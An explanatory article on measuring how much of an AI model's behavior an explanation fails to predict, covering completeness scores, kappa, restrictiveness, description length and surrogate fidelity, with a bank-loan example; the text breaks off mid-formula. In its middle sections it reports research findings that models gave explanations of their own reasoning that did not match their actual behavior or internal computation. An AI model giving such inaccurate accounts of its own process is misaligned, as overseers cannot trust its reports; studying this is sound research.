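# The Unexplained Residual of a Model's Behavior: How to Measure It and What to Do About It

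## What does it mean for part of a model's behavior to be unexplained?

The unexplained residual of an AI model's behavior is the part that a given explanation fails to predict. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training process adjusts, not from rules that a programmer wrote. People who build, audit or regulate these systems therefore explain them after the fact, usually in ordinary words, such as "the model turns down applicants with heavy debts" or "the model refuses requests for dangerous information." Such explanations tend to hold in most cases and fail in some. Naming the failures makes it possible to measure them, look for their causes and decide how much they matter.

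### Model, explanation and residual

Let f be a model that returns the output f(x) for an input x. We can test an explanation of f once we can use it to make predictions, so let g(x) be the output it predicts for x. When outputs are decisions, the residual on a set of inputs consists of the cases where f(x) and g(x) differ. When outputs are numbers, such as risk scores, the residual on each input is f(x) − g(x).

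Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use this set-up to compare several popular explanation methods. They compute each explanation on one part of the data, build g from it, and score g on another part that was not used to compute the explanation. Beyond what the explanation provides, g may learn only one overall level, because a more flexible g could learn what the explanation had left out, and the explanation would then get credit for information it never contained.

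When the explanation is free text, a reader has to use it to predict the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used other language models as the readers. In one task, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, then explains its answer. A second model predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. Across 18 models and seven datasets, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors predictors made without them, so most of the errors remained.

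Suppose a bank's model decides 10,000 loan applications and approves 9,000 of them. An analyst explains the model with three rules, one each for income, debt and missed payments. The rules also approve 9,000 applications, but they match the model's decision on only 9,500 of the 10,000, which leaves a residual of 500 decisions. The equal totals hide this because the model approves 250 applications that the rules reject and rejects 250 that the rules approve. Whether 500 is a lot depends partly on how many decisions a cruder explanation would get wrong, which completeness scores measure, and partly on whether the 500 have anything in common, which takes separate tests for patterns.

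To measure the residual, we compare the rules' predictions with the model's decisions, not with whether the borrowers later repaid. Suppose the model rejects a woman who would have repaid, and the three rules reject her too. The model has made a mistake, but the rules predicted its decision correctly, so her case adds nothing to the residual. A rule may also identify reliable borrowers very well and still describe poorly how this model picks them. Selbæk and Hammer score the same g twice, once against the real outcome and once against the model's output, and only the second score is relevant to the residual.

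Some research uses similar words for a different gap. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) studies models that must use a list of human concepts to make their predictions. If the list lacks information that the task requires, accuracy suffers, and designers may add an extra pathway to carry it. The missing information there is about the task, such as who will repay a loan, whereas the residual of an explanation is what the concepts leave out about a finished model's behavior, such as whom the bank's model approves.

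### Where a residual comes from

The 500 decisions could have different causes. One is that the model responds to something outside the explanation's human vocabulary, which is the set of concepts, named in ordinary words, that the explanation may use. If the model favors applicants who have held the same job for years, no rule using only income, debt and missed payments will reproduce the decisions that depended on job tenure.

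The analyst can easily fix this by adding a fourth rule, since "job tenure" is an ordinary phrase. Mayne and colleagues found what looks like a similar omission in GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. In a traffic dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Under its stated principle, it should have gone straight again, and the obvious missing concept is the victims' sex. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

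In harder cases, no word exists. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines form some concepts that humans lack. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it reflected a general pattern people still don't understand. Such gaps need not be permanent. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They showed these concepts to four top grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that illustrate them. The sample is small and unusual, but the improvement is evidence that people can expand their vocabulary to cover part of a residual.

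An explanation can also name every relevant concept but combine them wrongly. Suppose the bank's model penalizes debt only when an applicant's income is low. A rule that uses both income and debt, but treats debt the same way at every income, will mispredict the model's decisions on many well-paid applicants.

An explanation that adds up the average effect of each feature can explain none of the variation in a model's output. For example, a model might output the product of two independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Whichever value one feature takes, the output is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is 0. The explanation therefore predicts 0 for every input, even though the two features together fully determine the output. More generally, Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up their average effects gives the best possible additive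 explanation, so whatever it misses must come from interactions between features.

Real features, such as income and debt, are rarely independent, and the result no longer holds when they aren't. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the other explanation methods with this supposed ceiling on the real datasets, 48% of the scores exceeded it. An analyst with ordinary data therefore cannot assume that interactions account for everything an additive explanation misses.

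The last cause is randomness in the model's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network is a deterministic function. But a language model uses its network to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and a separate sampling step then draws one of them. The same question can get "yes" one time and "no" the next, and no explanation that predicts a single answer will match both.

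Mayne and colleagues estimated how much of the shortfall comes from randomness. They ran two models many times on the same questions and considered an ideal predictor that always names each model's most frequent answer. On a scale where 0% means that the explanations don't improve prediction and 100% means perfect prediction, Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6%, while the ideal predictor would have scored 77.8%. For gemma-3-27B-it, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between the explanations' score and perfect prediction for Qwen, and about a seventh for Gemma. The rest comes from shortcomings in the explanations or in how the predictor models used them.

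Defining f(x) as the model's output probabilities also keeps sampling randomness out of the residual. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, hold that an explanation of a network's mechanism should cover the network, not the sampling method. On that view, g has to predict the probabilities, so a g that predicts 70% fully explains an answer that comes out "yes" 70% of the time.

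### Inside a neural network

The discussion so far has considered only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also ask how much of the model's internal computation an explanation accounts for. That question requires a few terms, and the definitions here largely follow *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that represents the network's internal state at one layer and, for text, at one position in the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to the internal state instead of replacing it. One component of the layer, attention, brings in information from other positions. Another, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information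 at a single position. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule is:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

A neuron is a single unit in a layer and contributes one number. Many neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that correspond to one concept. These patterns are often directions in the space of possible activations. In the survey's sense, a pattern is a feature only if it appears when the concept does and strengthening or weakening it changes the behavior connected with that concept.

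A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to some explanation, carries out one behavior. Researchers usually test such an explanation by ablation, which means replacing part of the internal signal with zeros, its average value, or the signal from another input, and seeing what changes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these terms with one example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model they found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had identified with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered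 "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step towards its answer, although the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin working alongside it.

### Right answers from the wrong process

An explanation of a network's internals predicts activations as well as outputs, so it can leave a residual in either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if its outputs match the model's. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. An explanation can match the outputs perfectly even when its intermediate steps don't match the activations.

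Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92, while a parallel path works out that the last digit must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the paths produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

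We can treat that reply as the explanation g. Carrying the 1 predicts 95, and the same method predicts the right sum for any other pair of numbers, so g's output residual is zero wherever the model adds correctly. But g is wrong about what happens inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

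Lindsey and colleagues traced a more readable approximation of the network, so they treat the resulting diagrams as hypotheses that need testing on the original. One such test supports the last-digit path. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model was completing a journal citation, where the publication year can be calculated from the volume number and the year the journal began. When they replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

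Even a circuit taken from the network itself can match every output without establishing how the network computes them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, few enough for the researchers to list every possible circuit and run each with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 different sequences of logical steps that fitted its activations. All of these interpretations have an output residual of zero, although most contradict one another.

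Networks this small may exaggerate the problem, since large models learn many tasks and the number of readings fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several functions at once. But a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams whose explanations of how the same model solved the same task cannot both be right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this ambiguity as a basic limit of explanations that rest on inputs and outputs alone, because several explanations can fit the same behavior equally well.

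How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need the one true account of how it works. A bank that wants to forecast its model's decisions on next month's applicants, who will resemble this month's, can reasonably settle for an explanation that only matches the model's outputs. Such an explanation can fail when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may rely on different things, one on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. If the bank's model uses an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for income, a rule about income will predict its decisions well while the two are correlated, but will start to fail when the bank opens a branch in a town where rich and poor share a postcode.

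## How should the unexplained part be turned into a number?

The simplest number is raw agreement, the share of cases in which an explanation predicts the model's output correctly. The analyst's three rules match the bank model's decision on 9,500 of 10,000 applications, so their raw agreement is 95%. This is less impressive than it sounds because the model approves 90% of applicants. A rule that approves everyone would agree with the model 90% of the time without explaining anything about how the model selects applicants.

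Agreement also doesn't show which decisions the rules fail to predict. They miss 250 of the model's 9,000 approvals (2.8%) and 250 of its 1,000 refusals (25%). This difference matters if rejected applicants are the people who ask for reasons, because the rules can't explain a quarter of the refusals.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for comparing two people who sort the same cases, corrects agreement for chance. Imagine that the rules and the model each approve 90% of applicants, but independently of each other. Both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of applicants, and both would refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by luck alone. Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that the rules gain:

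kappa = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.13 / 0.18 ≈ 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Sometimes no predictor could reach 1, because the output is partly random or because the facts available to the explanation don't fully determine it. A low kappa can therefore result from a poor explanation or from a good explanation of something hard to predict.

### The completeness score

Economists have the same difficulty with theories of human behavior, since people who face identical choices often choose differently. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose comparing a theory with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

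completeness = (naive error − explanation's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The score is 0 if the theory predicts no better than a naive guess and 1 if no predictor with the same inputs could do better. A lookup table can estimate the best achievable error. For each distinct question, the table stores the average or most common answer from one part of the data, and its error on the rest is the estimate. This works when many people have answered each question.

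They tried the score in three domains. In the first, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure payment they would value as highly as each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that everyone names the lottery's average payout gives a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and may value gains and losses differently, reduces the error to 67.38. Even the lookup table has an error of 65.58, because students disagree about what a lottery is worth. Prospect theory is therefore 95% complete on these data. Expected utility theory, an older account in which people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, is 11% complete.

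The second domain was first moves in games, where players chose one of three actions in a game that was new to them. The theory assumed that players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take about their opponents. It predicted the wrong action 49% of the time in one group of games and 44% in another. The lookup table's error rate was also lower in the second group, at 34% against 41% in the first, and the theory's completeness was almost the same in both, at 68% and 67%. In games where one action was clearly the best reply to an opponent choosing at random, completeness was 97%, so the same theory can have very different scores on different sets of inputs.

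In the third domain, people made up sequences of eight coin flips and tried to make them look random. The task was to predict the last flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a 50% chance produces an error of 0.25, the better of two published theories produces 0.2492, and the lookup table produces 0.2441. The theory therefore achieves about 0.3% of the improvement that perfect prediction would bring, but 14% of the improvement that the lookup table shows is achievable. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) had earlier put the latter figure at about 15%.

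Kleinberg and his co-authors also examined whether the theories fell short because they lacked some important fact about the sequences or because they combined the right facts badly. Standard machine learning algorithms came close to the lookup table using only features that researchers had already proposed, which suggests that the theories combined those features badly. The 2019 results fit this reading, because a table that used only the number of heads so far was 59% complete.

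### Missing facts and badly combined facts

The same comparison works for the loan rules, with the model's decisions in place of people's choices. Always predicting approval gets 1,000 decisions wrong, and the rules get 500 wrong. The bank's model always returns the same decision for the same application, so someone with the full application and the model could predict every decision with no errors. The rules therefore score (1,000 − 500) / (1,000 − 0) = 50%.

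However, the rules use only income, debt and missed payments. Suppose the analyst trains a flexible predictor, such as a large collection of decision trees, on those three facts, and it matches the model on 9,700 of every 10,000 applications outside its training data. With this predictor as the ceiling, the rules score (1,000 − 500) / (1,000 − 300) = 5/7, or about 71%.

The three facts can be combined in a way that gets only 300 decisions wrong, so at least 200 of the rules' 500 misses come from combining those facts wrongly. At most 300 require facts outside the explanation's vocabulary, such as how long an applicant has held a job.

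These are bounds because the flexible predictor may not be the best one possible. Another algorithm, or more training data, might reduce its errors from 300 to 250. Bad combination would then account for at least 250 misses, and missing facts for at most 250. The 71% is an upper bound, because a better predictor would lower it, though never below the 50% that the rules score against a perfect predictor. The split also gives only totals, not the cause of each applicant's miss, because the flexible predictor may get some cases wrong that the rules get right.

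An explanation can score much too high when the ceiling is weak. In the first group of games, Fudenberg and colleagues also tried an ensemble of decision trees, which got 45% of the moves wrong, compared with 41% for the lookup table. If they had used the trees as the ceiling, the theory's score would have risen from 68% to about 81%, even though its predictions were no better. Small samples make the problem worse. With a tenth of the coin-flip data, the lookup table had an error of 0.2592, worse than the naive guess.

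Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, suggests varying the amount of data to see how much the predictions would improve with more. If the flexible predictor is still improving when it has used all the data, the ceiling is too low. Someone studying an AI model can usually get more data more easily than an economist can, by running the model on more cases. The extra cases need to resemble real ones, or the ceiling will apply to applicants the bank never sees.

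### Choosing the baseline and the error measure

The baseline affects the score as much as the ceiling does. Each row of this table describes the same three rules and the same 500 misses.

| Naive predictor | Ceiling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (5,000 wrong) | Perfect predictor | 90% |
| Random approval of 90% of applicants (1,800 wrong) | Perfect predictor | 72% |
| Approve everyone (1,000 wrong) | Perfect predictor | 50% |
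| Approve everyone (1,000 wrong) | Flexible predictor with the same three facts (300 wrong) | 71% |

The 72% in the second row is kappa, a completeness score with random approval as its baseline. Approving everyone is a more demanding baseline and usually a more sensible one, since an analyst who knows only the approval rate would do that. Similar choices affect the measures that researchers use inside networks, such as the faithfulness of a circuit and the fraction of variance that learned features leave unexplained.

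So far, every wrong decision has counted the same. Suppose the bank's model computes a risk score between 0 and 1 and refuses anyone above 0.5. If an explanation predicts 0.49 when the model returns 0.51, it gets the decision wrong but the score nearly right. If it predicts 0.52 when the model returns 0.99, it gets the decision right but the score badly wrong. Counting mismatched decisions penalizes only the first error, while squared error penalizes the second far more. Fudenberg, Gao and You, in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, treat the choice of error measure as a substantive modeling decision. An applicant needs the explanation to get the decision right, whereas a bank that sets interest rates from the risk score needs it to get the score right.

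### Do the concepts carry enough information?

The flexible predictor tested whether three facts contain enough information to reproduce the model's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a similar test for concepts inside a neural network. They represent each concept as a direction in one layer's activation space. To get an input's concept scores, they calculate how closely the activation for each part of the input, such as an image patch or ten consecutive words, lines up with each concept's direction, and set weak matches to zero.

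They then train a small network, g, to turn the concept scores back into an activation, and feed this to the remaining layers of the original model. If the concepts have captured what those layers need, the predictions should be about as accurate as before. The concept completeness score is:

(accuracy using only concept scores − accuracy of random guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of random guessing)

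The assumption behind the score is that the concept scores of a complete set are a sufficient statistic for the model's output. Once we know the concept scores, nothing else about the input would improve our prediction of that output.

One of their examples shows why checking concepts one at a time isn't enough. A model takes several independent yes/no facts, each true half the time, and returns 1 when an odd number of them are true. Together the facts have a completeness of 1, but removing any one of them drops completeness to 0, because the missing fact reverses the answer half the time. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, make a related criticism of methods that test only whether a concept is related to a prediction. An analyst using such methods may find several mildly relevant concepts and miss the main one. They suggest that users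 label more concepts that might be relevant when completeness is too low.

Yeh and colleagues' method found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Two of the concepts covered mostly negative phrases and two mostly positive ones. The network responded to these concepts when the researchers added phrases typical of each to the ends of reviews. Its average score, originally 0.516, fell to 0.103 with phrases from one negative concept and rose to 0.678 with phrases from one positive concept.

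The completeness score of 0.97 measures accuracy against the true labels of the reviews, not against the network's own answers, so it doesn't mean that only 3% of the network's behavior is unexplained. The network was about 90% accurate, and random guessing would be 50% accurate, so a completeness of 0.97 implies an accuracy of about 88.8% from the concepts alone. The concept version and the full network could therefore disagree on anywhere from about 1% of reviews, if their errors overlap as much as possible, to about 21%, if their errors don't overlap at all. To measure the residual, an analyst should score the concept version against the model's outputs instead of the true labels.

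With that change, concept completeness applies to the loan example. The flexible predictor removes 700 of the 1,000 errors left by approving everyone, so the three facts are at least 70% complete as a vocabulary. The rules achieve at most 5/7, or about 71%, of what the vocabulary allows. Multiplying 7/10 by 5/7 gives the 50% that the rules score overall. An analyst needs new concepts if the first number is low and better rules if the second is low.

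A high score for the vocabulary does not provide an explanation, because g can combine the concepts in ways nobody can follow. Training g can also be slow. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, a 2024 paper, shows that no training is needed in the simplest case, where there is one yes/no concept and the model answers yes or no. The score then depends only on how one-sided the model's answers are among inputs that have the concept and among those that don't.

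### Contributions that add up to the output

"Completeness" has an older meaning in work on feature attribution, which divides a single output among the features of the input. An attribution is complete if the contributions add up to the output, or to its difference from a reference output. For example, if the model gives an applicant a risk score 12 points above average, an attribution of 2 points to income, 4 to debt and 6 to missed payments is complete.

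Even meaningless contributions can be made to add up to the correct total. If the total is 12 points, someone could assign 1, 2 and 3 points at random and then double them. Any set of contributions whose sum isn't zero can be rescaled this way, so a correct sum is no evidence that the division is right.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, must also give equal shares to features with identical effects and nothing to a feature with no effect. Yeh and colleagues use them to divide a concept completeness score among the concepts. These conditions rule out arbitrary rescaling, but they still concern how to divide a number we already know. To find out what an attribution method leaves unexplained, we have to turn its attributions into predictions for new inputs, as Selbæk and Hammer did.

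### Explanations that could fit anything

A small residual counts in favor of an explanation only if the explanation could have failed. An analyst could "explain" the bank's model by listing all 10,000 applicants with the decision each received, which would leave no residual. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) argue more generally that if a theory of behavior can approximate most patterns, its fit to the actual data is not evidence that it is relevant.

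Testing on new cases exposes an explanation that is only a memorized list, but other overly flexible explanations can still pass. Given enough data, a decision tree with thousands of branches may learn to imitate the model and predict its new decisions very well, yet an analyst who reads the tree may not understand the model any better.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure how much a theory rules out. They generate random data sets that obey only basic constraints, such as that people prefer more money to less. They fit the theory to each data set and divide its error by the error of a naive rule. The average of these ratios, which they call restrictiveness, is 0 for a theory that fits every data set perfectly and 1 for a theory that fits them no better than the naive rule.

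Prospect theory has a completeness of 95%, but according to Liang its restrictiveness on two-outcome lotteries is only 0.28. It would have fitted many other patterns of answers nearly as well, so its success is weaker evidence than the 95% suggests. The theory of first moves in games had a lower completeness of 68%, but it fits most random data sets badly, so its success is better evidence that it captures a real regularity in how people play.

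The loan analyst could run a simple version of this test by shuffling the model's decisions among the applicants and refitting the explanation. A tree with a branch for every applicant would match the shuffled decisions perfectly, while three rules with one cut-off each would do hardly better than predicting approval for everyone. This test is easy to pass, though, because no sensible lender decides at random. It would be harder to show that the rules fit this model better than they fit other plausible lending models, such as ones in which a higher income never hurts an applicant.

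Much of an explanation's content can lie in its parameter values. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) tests theories using parameter values that earlier studies make plausible, rather than values fitted to the test data. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of their expectations, kept 3%. These are shares of each theory's own fitted score, so expected utility's completeness may be low even though it kept 85%. The theories' mathematical forms ruled out little conceivable behavior, while the parameter values from earlier studies ruled out most of what remained.

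"The model refuses applicants with heavy debts" is also too vague to test until someone says how heavy. If the analyst picks the cut-off that best matches the test decisions, part of the score comes from that choice. An analyst who commits to "debts above 40% of income" beforehand takes a greater risk of being wrong, so a small residual is stronger evidence for the explanation.

### Counting the length of the explanation

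Completeness and restrictiveness can disagree. The 2026 journal version of the restrictiveness paper by Fudenberg, Gao and Liang describes a frontier of theories that no rival beats on both measures, but the frontier cannot settle a contest between a more complete theory and a more restrictive one. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in a single number, the description length. The idea is that a good theory lets us record the data in less space:

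description length = −log(highest probability the theory can give the actual data) + complexity penalty

For each possible data set, we find the highest probability that any version of the theory gives it. The penalty is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. A theory that can fit many different data sets has a large penalty.

Counting a theory's adjustable parameters is a poor way to measure its flexibility. Cueva compares expected utility with dual theory, which explains attitudes to risk entirely by distorted probabilities. Both have two parameters, but the penalty is 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for dual theory, because dual theory can produce a much wider range of answers. In simulations where expected utility had generated the data, two standard criteria that base their penalty on the number of parameters picked the right theory only 48% of the time. Testing on held-out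 data picked it 68% of the time, and description length 99%.

A simpler form of description length adds the number of bits needed to state the explanation to the number needed to record its exceptions. In the loan example, suppose the analyst wants to send the model's decisions to a colleague who already has the applications. Without any explanation, recording which 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants the model refused takes about 4,690 bits. With the rules, the analyst needs to record only where they fail, which takes about 2,460 bits. Stating the three cut-offs, each chosen from about 1,000 possible values, adds about 30 bits. The rules therefore shorten the message by about 2,200 bits, or nearly half.

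If the analyst now adds the 500 exceptions to the explanation one by one, the residual falls to zero, but the total length stays the same because the 2,460 bits have only moved from the residual to the explanation. A fourth rule about job tenure, however, might add 10 or 20 bits to the explanation and remove a hundred exceptions, which would shorten the total.

Bits are harder to count when the explanation is in English. A phrase like "heavy debts" is short because the reader supplies the meaning, and two readers may supply different meanings. Word count is only a rough measure of an explanation's content, but reporting it shows when a smaller residual came from a much longer explanation.

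### Sampling error

If the bank only wants to know about these 10,000 decisions, the residual is exactly 5%. If the 10,000 are a random sample and the bank wants to know how well the rules will do on similar applicants, the 5% has a margin of error. For a proportion p in n independent cases, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.05, the margin is ±0.4 percentage points on 10,000 cases and ±2 points on 400. If an audit of 400 applications found 20 misses, the result would be compatible with a true residual from about 3% to 7%.

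Less common outcomes have wider margins. A sample of 400 would contain only about 40 refusals, and if the rules missed 10 of them, the 25% miss rate would have a margin of about ±13 points. The completeness score also has a wide margin, because it divides by the small number of errors that the naive predictor makes. When the benchmark is a perfect predictor, the rules' score of 50% has a margin of roughly ±4 points on 10,000 cases and ±22 points on 400, so a small audit could easily rank two explanations in the wrong order.

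An estimated ceiling adds its own uncertainty. In the lottery data, prospect theory's error and the lookup table's differ by only 1.8, while their standard errors are 4.5 and 3.0. Both predictors are scored on the same answers, so much of this noise probably cancels when we compare them. Still, the difference between 95% and, say, 92% is too small to read much into. These margins also don't account for the possibility that next year's applicants will differ from this year's.

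### What to report with a residual

A residual of 5% is hard to interpret or compare with another unless the analyst also states how it came about. For the loan rules, a full report would give:

- the baseline, which is approving everyone and gets 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions wrong;
- the ceiling, which is either a perfect predictor or a flexible predictor that uses the same three facts and gets 300 wrong;
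- the inputs, including where the 10,000 applications came from, which facts the rules use, and whether the analyst had seen any of the decisions when writing the rules;
- the error measure, which counts every mismatched decision equally, along with the separate miss rates of 2.8% for approvals and 25% for refusals;
- the length of the explanation, which is three cut-offs, and whether the analyst fixed them before the test;
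- the uncertainty, which is ±0.4 points for the residual and about ±4 points for the 50% completeness score.

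## How closely do simple stand-in models match the models they explain?

An analyst wrote the three loan rules by hand, but an algorithm can also find rules by imitating the bank's model. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, built to imitate a complex one. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the complex model's on a stated set of inputs. When the outputs are decisions, fidelity is the same as raw agreement, so a surrogate with 95% fidelity leaves a residual of 5%.

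### Building a surrogate

To build a surrogate of the bank's model, the analyst would:

1. run the model on 8,000 of the 10,000 applications;
2. label each application with the model's decision, ignoring whether the borrower repaid;
3. fit a decision tree to those labels, with a limit on its size;
4. run the tree and the model on the other 2,000 applications and count how often they agree.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no questions, such as whether income is below $30,000, with a decision at the end of each branch. At each step, the fitting algorithm picks the question that best separates the applicants the model approved from those it refused. A limit of three questions per applicant allows at most eight branches. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, trains a tree of this depth in the ordinary way, except that it uses a neural network's predictions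 instead of the original labels.

This tree is a global surrogate because it has to cover every applicant, whereas a local surrogate covers only inputs close to one case. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016). To explain one refusal, LIME generates many variations on the application and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and might show, for example, that an extra $1,000 of debt raises this applicant's risk score by two points. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes several similar methods that differ mainly in how they choose and weight the variations.

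### Extracting decision trees

Branches deep in a large tree contain little data. After six yes/no questions, 8,000 applications are split among 64 branches, an average of 125 each. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, address this by generating new inputs. They first fit a mixture of bell curves to the training data. Before splitting a branch, they draw new inputs from this mixture that satisfy every condition on the path to the branch, run the model on them, and choose the question that best separates the model's answers. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the branch, so it gets few new inputs deep in the tree.

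Their two main tasks were to explain a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote, and a controller that moves a simulated cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The forest predicted diabetes risk from 384 features of patients' medical records. At every tree size they tried, their trees had higher fidelity than both born-again trees and trees from CART, a standard algorithm that uses only the existing data. In larger trees, the new inputs greatly reduced overfitting, in which a tree fits accidents of its training data.

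They measured fidelity on yes/no tasks with the F1 score, which ignores cases that both models put in the more common class:

F1 = 2 × (cases both models put in the class) / (cases the surrogate puts there + cases the model puts there)

The loan rules and the bank's model agree on 95% of applicants. Each refuses 1,000, but they refuse only 750 of the same people, so the rules' F1 for refusals is 0.75. On smaller medical datasets, the extracted trees had an F1 of 0.957 for a forest that diagnoses breast cancer, compared with 0.945 for CART. For a prostate cancer forest, the extracted trees scored 0.900 and CART scored 0.818.

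A surrogate can match a poor model very well. The prostate cancer forest had an F1 of only 0.749 against the true outcomes, and the diabetes forest had an F1 of only 0.24.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them. When the algorithm drew 2,000 new inputs for each split, two trees had the same question in the same place 52% of the time. With 20,000 inputs, they matched 67% of the time, so about a third of the questions still depended on which inputs the algorithm drew.

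### Fidelity, complexity and coverage

Making a surrogate more complex usually increases its fidelity, but with diminishing returns. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built rules to imitate language models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Averaged over six tasks, rules with one variable matched 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions, rules with two matched 81.1%, and rules with 16 matched 88.8%. The 16-variable rules matched 98.3% of decisions on spam but only 75.0% on sarcasm.

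The choice of variables can matter more than their number. Gao and colleagues used variables from inside the classifiers, each recording whether the internal state points towards a particular word, such as "bad", which need not appear in the text. On five of the tasks, one such variable gave 80.4% fidelity, while rules using 32 words from the text gave 74.6%.

High fidelity can also require a surrogate too long to read quickly. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra could only send inputs to each model and receive predictions. Its surrogates reproduced 97.6% of the variance in the models' risk scores, but typically had 128 terms. A standard 42-term formula that the researchers fitted to each model reproduced 95.9%. Liu and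 Yang accept that a clinician could not take in the longer surrogates at a glance.

Reducing coverage, the range of inputs for which the surrogate should hold, can also increase fidelity. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear surrogates inside smaller and smaller circles around one point. As the circle shrank, fidelity rose and then leveled off, and the coefficient of one feature changed from positive to negative. Both signs are correct because the surrogates describe different regions. For example, larger debts might go with approval among all loan applicants because wealthy people borrow more, while more debt would still hurt a particular low-income applicant's chances.

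A surrogate is also useless if its coverage is very low. A formula that holds only for applicants whose income is within $100 of one person's may be almost perfectly faithful, but it is little help in understanding how the bank's model treats anyone else.

### Fidelity depends on the test inputs

Even for a fixed surrogate and a fixed model, fidelity changes with the inputs used to measure it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes this explicit for models that output probabilities:

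D = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs x drawn from μ

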